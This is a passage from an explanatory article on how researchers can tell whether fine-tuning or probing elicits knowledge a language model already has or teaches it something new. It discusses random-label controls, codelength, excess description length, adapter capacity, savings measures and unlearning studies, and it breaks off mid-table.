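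The method is unreliable, though. The 26.8-point gain came mostly from four of eight runs, and across twelve checkpoints from this later period, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Mao and colleagues also often report the best run, which they could identify only by using the correct answers. Picking one run out of 32 conveys at most five bits of information, far too few to teach arithmetic, but it makes the method look more effective than it is on average. In one comparison, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

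Another of their experiments replaced each maths problem with meaningless random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Training with random rewards then raised one checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never rose above 23%. The large gain therefore depended on telling the model what kind of task to practise, but training required no real problems or correct answers.

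### When random labels fail

If random labels raise the score by more than the list of possible answers can explain, the target model must have supplied the rest of the gain. But if random labels don't raise the score, that doesn't support the conclusion that correct labels taught the answers, because correct labels can also show the model which task the researcher means.

Suppose a prompt lists names and cities without saying how they are related. The target model may know where people were born, died and worked. "Dante, Florence" suggests birthplaces, since he died in Ravenna, but a random pair such as "Dante, Siena" doesn't show which relation is meant. With random cities, the model might answer with places of death and score badly, even if it stores every birthplace. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the same limit for internal coherence maximization. If somebody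 has an unusual preference for poems about the sun, the algorithm can't discover it without labels and does no better than chance.

The Gender dataset shows that random labels can fail even when correct ones aren't needed. Random labels scored lower there than no examples, but one round of bootstrapping matched the score from correct labels. The model generated the bootstrapped labels itself, so it already had what it needed to reach that score. The evidence is modest because correct labels scored only about three points higher than no examples (78% against 75%).

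The OLMo checkpoint that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones is harder to interpret. The correct rewards may have taught it arithmetic, or they may have reinforced a method it already had but rarely used. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints that scored 3.5% before training, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The checkpoint that reached 55% must have started with something the other lacked, which could have been the skill itself or only a better basis for learning it.

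If training on random cities fails, the researcher can state the task in words and try again, or give the model a few correct examples. Picking one of four possible relations takes only two bits, while the birthplaces of her 200 held-out people take about 650. If four correct examples help as much as 800, the examples probably just showed the model what she was asking for.

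## Can the amount of training needed separate recall from new learning?

A model that stores the birthplaces may need only a few correct examples before it starts giving them. More training ought to be needed if the model doesn't store them, because it then has to learn what it can from the examples. Counting examples measures this difference only roughly, since an example teaches the model almost nothing if the model already assigned a high probability to the answer. Some researchers therefore measure training in bits.

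### Putting a price on each answer

In information theory, encoding an answer takes −log₂ p bits if the predictor gave it probability p. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, an answer with probability 1/4 takes two, and an answer with probability 1 takes none. This number of bits is the predictor's loss on that answer. To find the codelength of a set of labels, a learner predicts each label in turn and trains on it before predicting the next. The codelength is the sum of the learner's losses on these predictions.

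The name comes from a story about sending messages. Alice has a list of people and their cities, and Bob has only the people's names. They have identical copies of an untrained probe and have agreed how to train it. Alice encodes the first city using the probe's prediction, so a city to which the probe assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to send. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they move on to the next person. By the end, Bob has all the cities and the trained probe, although Alice never sent him its parameters.

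If the researcher's probe uses only how common each city is, encoding the birthplaces of her 800 people takes about 3.26 bits each, or about 2,600 bits in total. If the target model's activations make birthplaces easy to read, only the first few dozen birthplaces take that many bits each. The codelength is short when the probe reaches high accuracy after few training examples.

### Equal accuracy at different prices

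In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov used codelength to repeat Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random tags. Retraining a probe after each of 950,000 words would have taken too long, so they encoded the tags in blocks. They encoded the first 0.1% of the data as if all 45 tags were equally likely, trained a probe on it, and used that probe to encode the next 0.1%. They continued with larger and larger blocks, training a new probe on all the earlier data each time, until the last block held half the data. The table gives accuracies in per cent and codelengths in thousands of bits for a probe with two hidden layers.

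| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate with random tags than with real ones, because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence, which the embeddings leave out. Yet the random tags take 75% more bits. The probe can learn a word's random tag only from examples of that word, whereas patterns in the real tags can carry over to new words.

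Voita and Titov tested ten probes of different sizes and shapes. On the embeddings, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags always had the longer codelength. Voita and Titov conclude that researchers who use codelength don't need to search for a good probe. Their figures support this for the ranking of the two sets of tags and for the real tags, whose codelength on the first layer was between 87,000 and 96,000 bits with every probe. The codelength of the random tags on that layer ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits, so the size of the gap still depends on the probe.

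They also used a second method, which directly penalizes the probe's parameters and removes units that don't help enough to outweigh their penalty. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probe for real tags on ELMo's first layer kept 55 and 35 units, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Labels that the probe could learn from little data also needed only a small probe.

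Codelength also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the layers above them with random ones. The table compares the first layer of each version. Codelengths are again in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random | Codelength, embeddings alone |
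|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Who did what to whom | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

For parts of speech, the random layers are only two points less accurate, but encoding the tags takes 53% more bits. Zhang and Bowman had to shrink the probe's training data to see such a gap, while codelength includes the small training sets automatically. In the last row, however, the random layers do worse than the embeddings alone, and by the method that includes parameters in the codelength, ELMo's second trained layer has a slightly longer codelength than the random one.

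Codelength may add less when researchers compare trained models with each other. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, used only ordinary probe scores, partly because an earlier study of models trained on different amounts of text found the same trends with both measures.

### Subtracting what nobody could have learned

A long codelength can mean that the learner was slow to find a pattern, or that there was no pattern to find. Donoway and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the price that remains after training. They call the result the excess description length, or EDL:

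EDL = (sum of the losses on the n training labels, each taken before training on that label) − n × (average loss on new examples after training)

Only the first pass through the data counts towards the sum. Bob can train for many more passes without hearing from Alice, because he already has the labels. Voita and Titov made a similar subtraction to estimate a probe's description length, but they used the final loss on the training data. Donoway and colleagues use the loss on new examples, so memorising the training set does not count as learning.

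A hypothetical example shows how the sum works. A researcher fine-tunes three models on eight four-choice questions, one question at a time. The first model already has the required skill and only has to identify the task. The second lacks the skill and learns it from the examples. The third is trained on random answers.

| Model | Losses on the eight answers, in bits | Codelength | Price of eight new answers | EDL |
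|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 2, 0.8, 0.3, then 0.2 five times | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Learns the skill | 2 four times, then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Gets random answers | 2 eight times | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |

The first two models start out guessing and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 87% for the right answer. Comparing accuracy before and after training would show no difference between them, but the second model had to take in about four times as many bits to reach that loss.

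### Rules, formats and noise

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with a series of simplified learning problems. In the simplest, the labels are random. Learning them doesn't help the learner with new examples, so its average loss stays the same and the EDL is zero, as in the last row of the table.

The EDL can also fall below zero. Suppose the third model trains repeatedly on its eight random answers until it has memorised them, and this makes it answer new questions confidently but mostly wrongly. If its loss on new questions rises from 2 bits to 3, the EDL is 16 − 24 = −8 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if no training step is expected to make predictions worse, but memorising random answers breaks that condition.

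In another of their problems, the learner already has several rules, and a single example shows which one applies. If four rules give four different answers to the first question, the right answer takes two bits to specify and identifies the rule, so later answers need no more bits. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain how models can pick up a task from one example, since those two bits improve predictions on any number of future questions.

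Their paper is less clear about how many bits one label can contribute. One proposition limits this to the entropy of the label, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. According to a later passage, a label with little entropy can share log₂ m bits of mutual information with the choice among m rules. That can't be right, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. But the limit in the proposition holds only on average. If just one of 16 equally likely rules gives the answer "yes", then a "yes" provides four bits and a "no" about 0.09, for an average of 0.34. A single surprising answer can therefore exceed the limit, though a researcher can't expect every example to be so informative.

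A third problem is the answer format. A language model normally chooses among many thousands of words or word pieces, so its first loss may be high just because it assigned little probability to a single letter from A to D. Suppose its loss on the random answers is 6 bits, then 3, then 2 for each of the remaining six. The EDL is now 21 − 16 = 5 bits, twice that of the model that had the skill, even though this model has learned only to answer with one of four letters. The proof that random labels give an EDL of zero assumes that the model starts close to the best possible guess.

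Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. The researcher can check whether this worked by repeating the fine-tune with shuffled labels. If the EDL is still clearly positive, some of the bits she measured on the real labels probably came from the model learning the format or how common each answer is.

### More data, more or less per example

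The invented models can also show how the amount of data matters. Suppose that training stops after one pass, that the loss on a new question equals the loss the next training question would have had, and that this loss stays at 0.2 after the eighth question. The table gives the EDL divided by the number of examples.

| Training examples | Has the skill | Learns the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
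| 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish elicitation from teaching. When a model already has a capability, the first examples account for most of the improvement, and the EDL per example only falls. When the model has to learn the capability, the EDL per example may rise at first, because the examples become useful only once there are enough of them.

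After four examples, total EDL is higher for the model that has the skill (2.5 bits) than for the one that doesn't (1.6 bits), because the second model has hardly learned anything yet. Totals are therefore comparable only between models that have improved by about the same amount.

Donoway and colleagues derive the rise from a model of a task with K separate concepts, each of which the learner masters the first time it meets it. If an unknown concept costs Δ bits more than a known one, then after n examples the expected EDL is approximately:

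EDL = Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

The first term inside the brackets is the number of concepts the learner has encountered, each of which required Δ extra bits once. The second is the number of unfamiliar concepts it would still encounter in n new examples. The EDL per example peaks at about n = 1.8K and then falls.

If a task has ten concepts, the peak comes at about 18 examples, so a researcher whose smallest training set has 50 would miss the rise and might conclude from the fall that the model already had the capability. Format learning can also produce an early fall, even when the model goes on to learn something new. Seeing a rise is therefore better evidence that training taught the capability than seeing only a fall is that the model recalled it.

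The theory paper previews experiments with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. According to the preview, the experiments showed both signatures, and shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero. The most useful experiment changed what the model knew by teaching it a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. This made a task that had looked like teaching look like elicitation, and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

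*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) also uses EDL and is probably the full account of these experiments. Its abstract describes the difference between elicitation and teaching as orders of magnitude; the factor of 10 to 100 comes from the theory paper. The abstract also reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. The tasks include arithmetic, multi-step reasoning, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Controlled experiments link the patterns causally to a model's prior knowledge.

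Pre-teaching is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, because a model may need few examples simply because it learns better. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same training gave the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions small gains or made them worse. The larger model may have had the ability already, as the paper suggests, or it may have learned more from each example. A reasoning trace can also run to thousands of words, so 29 of them may not be a small amount of information.

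After training, the smaller models had a lower loss on new examples, even though their performance on reasoning tasks barely changed. EDL is calculated from losses, so it could have been clearly positive for these models. It measures how much better a model predicts the text it is scored on, which may not be what the researcher wants the model to do.

### Facts with no pattern between them

The tasks in these experiments mostly require skills, and a skill learned on some examples carries over to others. But learning one isolated fact, such as Dante's birthplace, doesn't teach a model another, such as John Donne's.

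Suppose each of a million people counts as one concept in the formula above, and a model that knows nothing about any of them trains on 800. The expected EDL is about one bit, compared with a codelength of about 2,600 bits. That one bit comes from the small chance that a test person is also one of the 800. If the training and test sets share no people, the expected EDL is zero, although the model may have learned 800 birthplaces perfectly and teaching was supposed to give a high EDL.

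The next table applies this to the researcher's 800 people, with invented figures in bits.

| What the target model has | Codelength of 800 cities | Price of 800 new cities after training | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The birthplaces, and it already gives them when asked | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The birthplaces, but it needs a few examples | 430 | 400 | 30 |
| No birthplaces, and names reveal nothing | 2,600 | 2,600 | 0 |
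| No birthplaces, but surnames give clues | 2,400 | 2,160 | 240 |

The first and third rows have the same EDL but opposite meanings. She can tell them apart by the codelength or, more simply, by how many held-out people the model gets right. A low EDL suggests recall only if accuracy on held-out people also rose a good deal, as it would in the second row.

EDL therefore adds little to an ordinary test on held-out people when the facts have no pattern. It is more useful when surnames give clues, since the model in the fourth row needed eight times as many bits as the model in the second row and ended up with worse predictions.

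A low EDL and a large gain mean the knowledge was probably in the model before fine-tuning. But it could be general knowledge of surnames, which the model needed only a few examples to start using, rather than knowledge about these particular people.

None of this applies if a researcher trains the model on the same facts she tests. Any model will then improve, so she would have to check whether it learns them faster than a model that had never seen them before.

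### How much fits into a small update?

Another way to limit what fine-tuning can teach is to train only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only randomly chosen parameters of a language model. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered, across different tasks and model families.

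Whether so few parameters could have held new knowledge depends on how many bits each can store. A parameter in the common 32-bit format can hold at most 32 bits, so ten can hold at most 320. In practice the limit is much lower, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the memorization limit for LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the smallest adapter has only 2,000 parameters, arranged as a column and a row whose product is added to the matrix.

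Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern that could help predict it. If a trained adapter reduces a sequence's codelength to 200 bits, it must have stored 504 bits about that sequence. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when the whole model was trained. The smallest adapters on two Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped.

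At two to three bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 to 300 bits, far fewer than the 2,600 needed to store 800 birthplaces. So an update of that size can't have taught a model many facts. It could still have taught a format or a habit of giving common answers, and either might close much of the gap on some tasks. This argument doesn't apply to the 95% figure, because an update of 10,000 parameters could hold about 20,000 bits, enough for all 800 birthplaces several times over. The comparison is rough, because Tan and colleagues measured adapters rather than scattered single parameters, and they found that capacity depends on where the adapter is placed. In one Qwen model, an adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter in one type of layer as in another.

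Most elicitation procedures have more than enough capacity to store a new fact. The smallest adapter on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model had 550,000 parameters and could store over a million bits. Even a prompt of 190 trained vectors could store about 7,000 bits, at only 0.19 bits per parameter.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the small frozen model with a random one. The adapter first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on the random model, compared with 2.80 on the trained one, because the random model's outputs were too weak to make any token much likelier than the rest. After they added a single trainable number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the trained one. An adapter's success in learning its training facts is therefore no evidence that the model underneath already contained any information about them.

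Donoway and colleagues report a different threshold, measured in EDL per trained parameter. This ratio rises as the adapter shrinks, and at some point the adapter falls behind full fine-tuning. According to the theory paper's preview, this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. *Bits That Count* also claims that EDL predicts when LoRA will fall behind, but gives no figures in its abstract.

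The two thresholds may have different causes, which could explain why elicitation has the lower one despite being the easier job. The elicitation thresholds are some 20 to 340 times below the 2 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues found an adapter could store. An adapter that fails at these thresholds is nearly empty, so it can't be failing for lack of storage. It may have too few parameters to steer the model towards what it has already learned. The teaching threshold is close enough to the storage limit that lack of room is a plausible explanation. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both thresholds is still an open question.

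### The same model, trained differently

EDL depends on how the researcher trains the model as well as on the knowledge already in the model. Donoway and colleagues make this point with two learning rates, one ten times smaller than the other. With the smaller rate, the loss stays high for longer, so the codelength is larger even if both runs reach the same final loss.

If the invented model that already had the skill were trained with a lower learning rate, its eight answers might take 2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits to encode. If it still reached a loss of 0.2, its EDL would be 8.6 − 1.6 = 7.0 bits instead of 2.5. That is closer to the 10.4 bits of the model that had to learn the skill, even though the first model's knowledge hasn't changed.

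Batching can hide the difference. Most fine-tunes process several examples before each update, and EDL counts each example's loss before that update. If the researcher puts all eight questions into one batch, both models have a loss of 2 bits on every answer. With a final loss of 0.2 bits per answer, both have an EDL of 14.4 bits. When a model may need only two or three examples, she has to update it after each one to see the difference.

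She should therefore use the same settings for every model she compares, and check that her conclusion holds when she changes the learning rate. EDL also depends on the order of the examples, so a single run gives only an estimate. Donoway and colleagues expect the random variation in EDL to grow with the square root of the number of examples, which makes it a serious problem in small sets, where the EDL of a model that already knows the answers may be only a few bits.

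Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on given answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns about an answer only if it produces that answer itself. Tan and colleagues compared the two on a task in which some training records contained a two-digit secret. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the secrets, while a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that GRPO could reward. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO did.

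Reinforcement learning is thus less likely to teach a model an arbitrary fact, and if it does elicit one, the model could probably produce it before the training. This inference is much weaker for the birthplaces, because with only ten cities to choose from, a model that doesn't know the answer will still guess it fairly often, and rewards can then teach it.

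## How fast would a model that never saw the fact learn it?

The controls so far don't measure how much the target model gained from reading about the researcher's 1,000 people. To measure this, she can compare the target with a never-exposed model, which is otherwise similar but whose training data contained nothing about them.

She can use it in two ways. In a held-out test, she runs the same elicitation procedure on both models with the 800 training people and compares their scores on the other 200. In direct training, she trains both models on the birthplaces of those 200 and counts how many times each model must see them before it gives them correctly. Both models will eventually score well in direct training because it includes the answers, so she compares only how fast they learn.

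### Testing on held-out people

Suppose the researcher trains her usual probe on the never-exposed model's activations, and the probe gets 36% of the held-out birthplaces right, compared with 62% for the target model and 31% for the name classifier. The never-exposed model may do a little better than the name classifier because its training text covered many other Italians, and it learned which surnames belong to which region.

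The difference between the models is 26 points, or 52 people. This is a low estimate of how many birthplaces the probe read from the target model, because it leaves out stored birthplaces that the never-exposed model happened to guess. If the probe reads a share k of the birthplaces and guesses the rest as well as it does with the never-exposed model, then:

0.62 = k + 0.36 × (1 − k)

This gives k = 0.41, or about 81 people. The estimate assumes that stored birthplaces are as easy to guess as the others, which may be wrong if famous people have more typical names.

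### Learning the same thing twice

Direct training goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. In experiments he published in 1885, he learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give his formula:

savings = (L − Lₜ) / L

L is the time or number of repetitions he needed the first time, and Lₜ is what he needed after a delay t. If relearning took half as long, savings were 50%.

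Ebbinghaus had timed his own first attempt, but nobody counted how often the target model had to read about Marco Rossi in its original training. The researcher therefore takes L from the never-exposed model and Lₜ from the target model. One exposure is a round of training in which a model sees each of the 200 birthplaces once. After every round, she asks the model for all 200 cities, and she stops when it gets 80% of them right.

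The target model might simply learn faster. To check, she invents another 200 people with similar names and random cities, and trains fresh copies of both models on them.

| People | Exposures, never-exposed model | Exposures, target model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | 3 | 75% |
| Invented | 12 | 10 | 17% |

Neither model could have known anything about the invented people, so the 17% advantage reflects general learning ability. With that advantage alone, the target model would have needed about 10 exposures for the real people. It needed 3, which is 70% fewer.

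She should also compare the never-exposed model's two figures. If it had learned the real people's cities in 7 exposures and the invented people's in 12, she should suspect that some of the real cities could be guessed from surnames, or that the real people had appeared in its training data after all.

### Why psychologists gave up on savings

Murre and Chessa list several objections that led psychologists to abandon the measure, and each has a counterpart here. People get better at learning syllables with practice, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began his experiments. The researcher can likewise first train both models on other people's birthplaces to teach them the answer format.

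Savings are also unreliable if learning stops at the first or second perfect recitation. A lower criterion, such as 80% of the list, helps. Stopping at each person's first correct answer would be especially risky with only ten cities, because a model that guessed at random after every round would name the right city at least once in 12 rounds for about 72% of people.

The most serious objection is that savings of 75% don't mean that three quarters of a memory is left unless every repetition strengthens it by the same amount. Murre and Chessa prove that, under that assumption, savings equal the fraction of the memory's strength that survives, however strong it was at first. They argue that the assumption fits Ebbinghaus's own data. He took 1,270 seconds to learn lists he had not read the day before, 863 seconds if he had read them 32 times, and 454 seconds if he had read them 64 times. Each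 reading therefore saved him nearly 13 seconds, over both the first 32 readings and the next 32.

There is less reason to expect this of a neural network. Suppose nine exposures raise the never-exposed model's probability for the right city only from 10% to 15%, and three more take it past the criterion. A target model that started at 15% would need only the last three of those twelve exposures, a saving of 75%, even though it stored very little. Large savings are therefore a sign that the target model had a head start, but they don't measure how much of the fact it stores.

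Ebbinghaus also tested only himself. Murre and Dros (2015) point out in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* that this leaves it unclear whether other people would forget in the same way. Comparing one target model with one that never saw the fact has a similar weakness, since two training runs can differ by chance.

### Where to get a never-exposed model

The most direct way to find out is to train two models from scratch on the same text, with the facts removed from one model's copy. Deeb and Roger (2024) called filtering the data and repeating the original training impractical because the datasets are so large. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

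O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of all documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. The researchers gave every model the same architecture and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, repeating a little text for the filtered models to reach that total. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

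A filter for birthplaces could remove too little or too much. If it removes only sentences like "Marco Rossi was born in Siena", the supposedly never-exposed model may still be trained on text that calls him a Siena native or mentions that his parents ran a bakery there when he was small. It then learns his birthplace too quickly, and the measured savings are too low. If the filter removes every document that names any of the 1,000 people, the model may also learn much less about Italian towns and surnames. Its scores are then too low, which makes the target model appear to store more than it does.

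Using invented facts takes much less compute. The researcher can fine-tune a model on made-up people and use the original model as the one that never saw the facts. Both start with the same general ability, and the original training data cannot contain a paraphrase of the facts. But a model can still guess made-up details that fit the names, and it may store facts from a short fine-tune differently from facts it read in its original training. Deeb and Roger found large differences between the two kinds of fact when they tried to remove them.

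A third option is an older model whose training text ends before the fact became public. This doesn't help with people who have been famous for decades, but it could work for a footballer who became known last year. The older model's training text might still include a report from his youth club that mentions his home town. Developers also tend to change more than the training text's end date between models, so the newer model may learn everything faster. The test on invented people can partly correct for this.

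### Facts that a model hides and facts that it lacks

Research on unlearning uses these comparisons to find out whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger use a held-out test. They train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to forget 785 facts, retrain it on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157 with multiple-choice questions. They then calculate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

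For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had not much damaged the model's other abilities. The original model goes through the same retraining, so getting better at multiple-choice questions can't by itself raise the rate.

With four options per question, a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right, so its recovery rate wouldn't be zero. Deeb and Roger ran this control on their invented birth years. They took a model that had never seen them, trained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% is probably luck, because they picked the best result from several learning rates and stopping points.

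Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on the invented birth years. A never-exposed model would have a recovery rate of about 32% if the original model scored about 98%, as it did at one stage of a related experiment. This control therefore suggests a stronger reading of their result, that these two methods may have removed nearly all the information or hidden it where retraining couldn't reach it.

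Deeb and Roger lacked a model that had never seen the facts from the original training. They relied instead on choosing facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. A model that had never seen a date might still guess it from general knowledge of the period, but such guesses seem unlikely to explain recovery rates as high as 88%.

Deeb and Roger decided against training a model directly on the fact being tested because that approach lacks a reliable baseline. If a model gives a fact again after 50 training steps, a model that never had the fact might need more steps or fewer. Some protective methods also deliberately slow fine-tuning, so a model that still stores a fact could need more exposures than one that never saw it. Deeb and Roger tried one such method, RepNoise, and after testing many learning rates, they reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning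 the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues directly compared hidden knowledge with missing knowledge. Alongside the filtered models, they took the model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the activations a model produces for dangerous text. Before any further training, the two approaches suppressed the dangerous biology about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology didn't change. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to that biology, so it can't have taught the circuit-broken model the answers.

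O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden topics, and the filtered models were still resistant at the end. According to the paper, several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo existing protections. These figures imply savings of well over 90% in training steps, but this is only a rough guide because, as the researchers warn, fine-tuning attacks from different studies are hard to compare. The experiment is also closer to direct training than to a held-out test, since the scientific text may contain some of the answers.

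O'Brien and colleagues also needed a guessing baseline for their multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, and they had trained their models only until the models reached 50%, so the unfiltered model was barely ahead of a rule that involves no biology. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which a model never sees the options side by side.

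Even so, the filtered models' scores sometimes rose for reasons other than learning the facts. They often rose when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on deliberately false documents about biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models attend more to biological concepts, which made shortcuts in the questions easier to exploit. A small gain in a model that never saw the facts therefore does not prove that it has learned any of them.

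### Facts that a model half knows

A researcher without a second model can still compare facts within the target model. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the codes for medical terms in a standard list, the Human Phenotype Ontology. For example, the code for ataxia is HP:0001251. They fine-tuned the model on 800 pairs of terms and codes for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with five wordings of each pair per epoch. The model gave 2.8% of the codes correctly before training and had learned 71.9% by the end.

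Before training, they had also asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that pair. The list has 18,961 terms, so a model that picked existing codes at random would pass this test for about one term in 380.

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average epochs before the model gave the right code | 2.9 | 11.4 |
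| Fastest learning, share of pairs per epoch | 21.1% (epoch 2) | 9.7% (epoch 4) |
| Pairs learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The more often the model had given the right code in the 50 attempts, the faster it learned the pair. Pairs it had answered correctly in at least 10% of attempts took 1.0 epoch to learn on average, compared with 3.4 for the other pairs with latent knowledge.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi summarise the difference as a hazard ratio of 2.6 (2.72 in their table of results). At a given point in training, the model was 2.6 times as likely to learn one of the remaining codes if it had latent knowledge of that code, after allowing for how often the term and code appear in medical sources. The ratio changed during training, so this figure is an average.

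They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of learning speed. That ranking depends partly on the units, because they compare having latent knowledge with not having it but measure the other factors in standard deviations. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of diseases linked to a term multiplied the learning rate by 2.42, nearly as much as latent knowledge did.

Putting the average epochs into Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of 75%, the same as for the invented birthplaces. But this figure compares different facts in the same model, so the facts with latent knowledge may have been easier to learn. Adjusting for how common the facts are corrects only for differences in difficulty that the counts capture. Training a never-exposed model on the same codes would show whether it also learns the ones the original model had latent knowledge of faster than the rest.

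Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the same kind of model on 400 codes from another list, the Gene Ontology, and withheld 400 more as a test. The model already gave 21 of the withheld codes correctly before training, and it gave 22 of the other 379 (5.8%) correctly at some point during training. Nearly all of these 22 were among the 40 or so codes it had latent knowledge of. For codes with latent knowledge, it was about 14 times as likely to start giving the right code.

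Because the withheld codes weren't in the training data, and most are hard to guess, the fine-tune probably brought out knowledge the model already had. But the count includes any code that was right in even one of 20 checks, so a few may have been lucky guesses. A fine-tune can also make a model worse at the held-out facts it is supposed to bring out. Of the 43 codes the model knew at the start, it later got 24 wrong at least once, and withheld codes were more at risk than codes in the training set.

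### Known and unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman and colleagues, introduced SliCK, a finer way to sort facts. The researchers test the model on each question many times, using different sets of worked examples in the prompt. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model always answers correctly and Unknown if it never does, with MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown in between. After fine-tuning, accuracy on test questions was above 95% for HighlyKnown facts and progressively lower for MaybeKnown, WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts.

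When Gekhman and colleagues sorted the questions using fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model got more of the Unknown questions right, evidently because some of them were about facts the model could already give. So "unknown" means that the model failed a number of attempts, not that it never saw the fact.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues used the same sorting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version, on a mix of 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The model gave nearly all the known facts correctly within one or two epochs and learned the unknown ones later. Meanwhile, its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training data rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points.

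They also tried training only some of the model's parameters. Attention layers pass information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers process each word separately. The table gives final accuracies as percentages.

| What they trained | Known facts in training | Unknown facts in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
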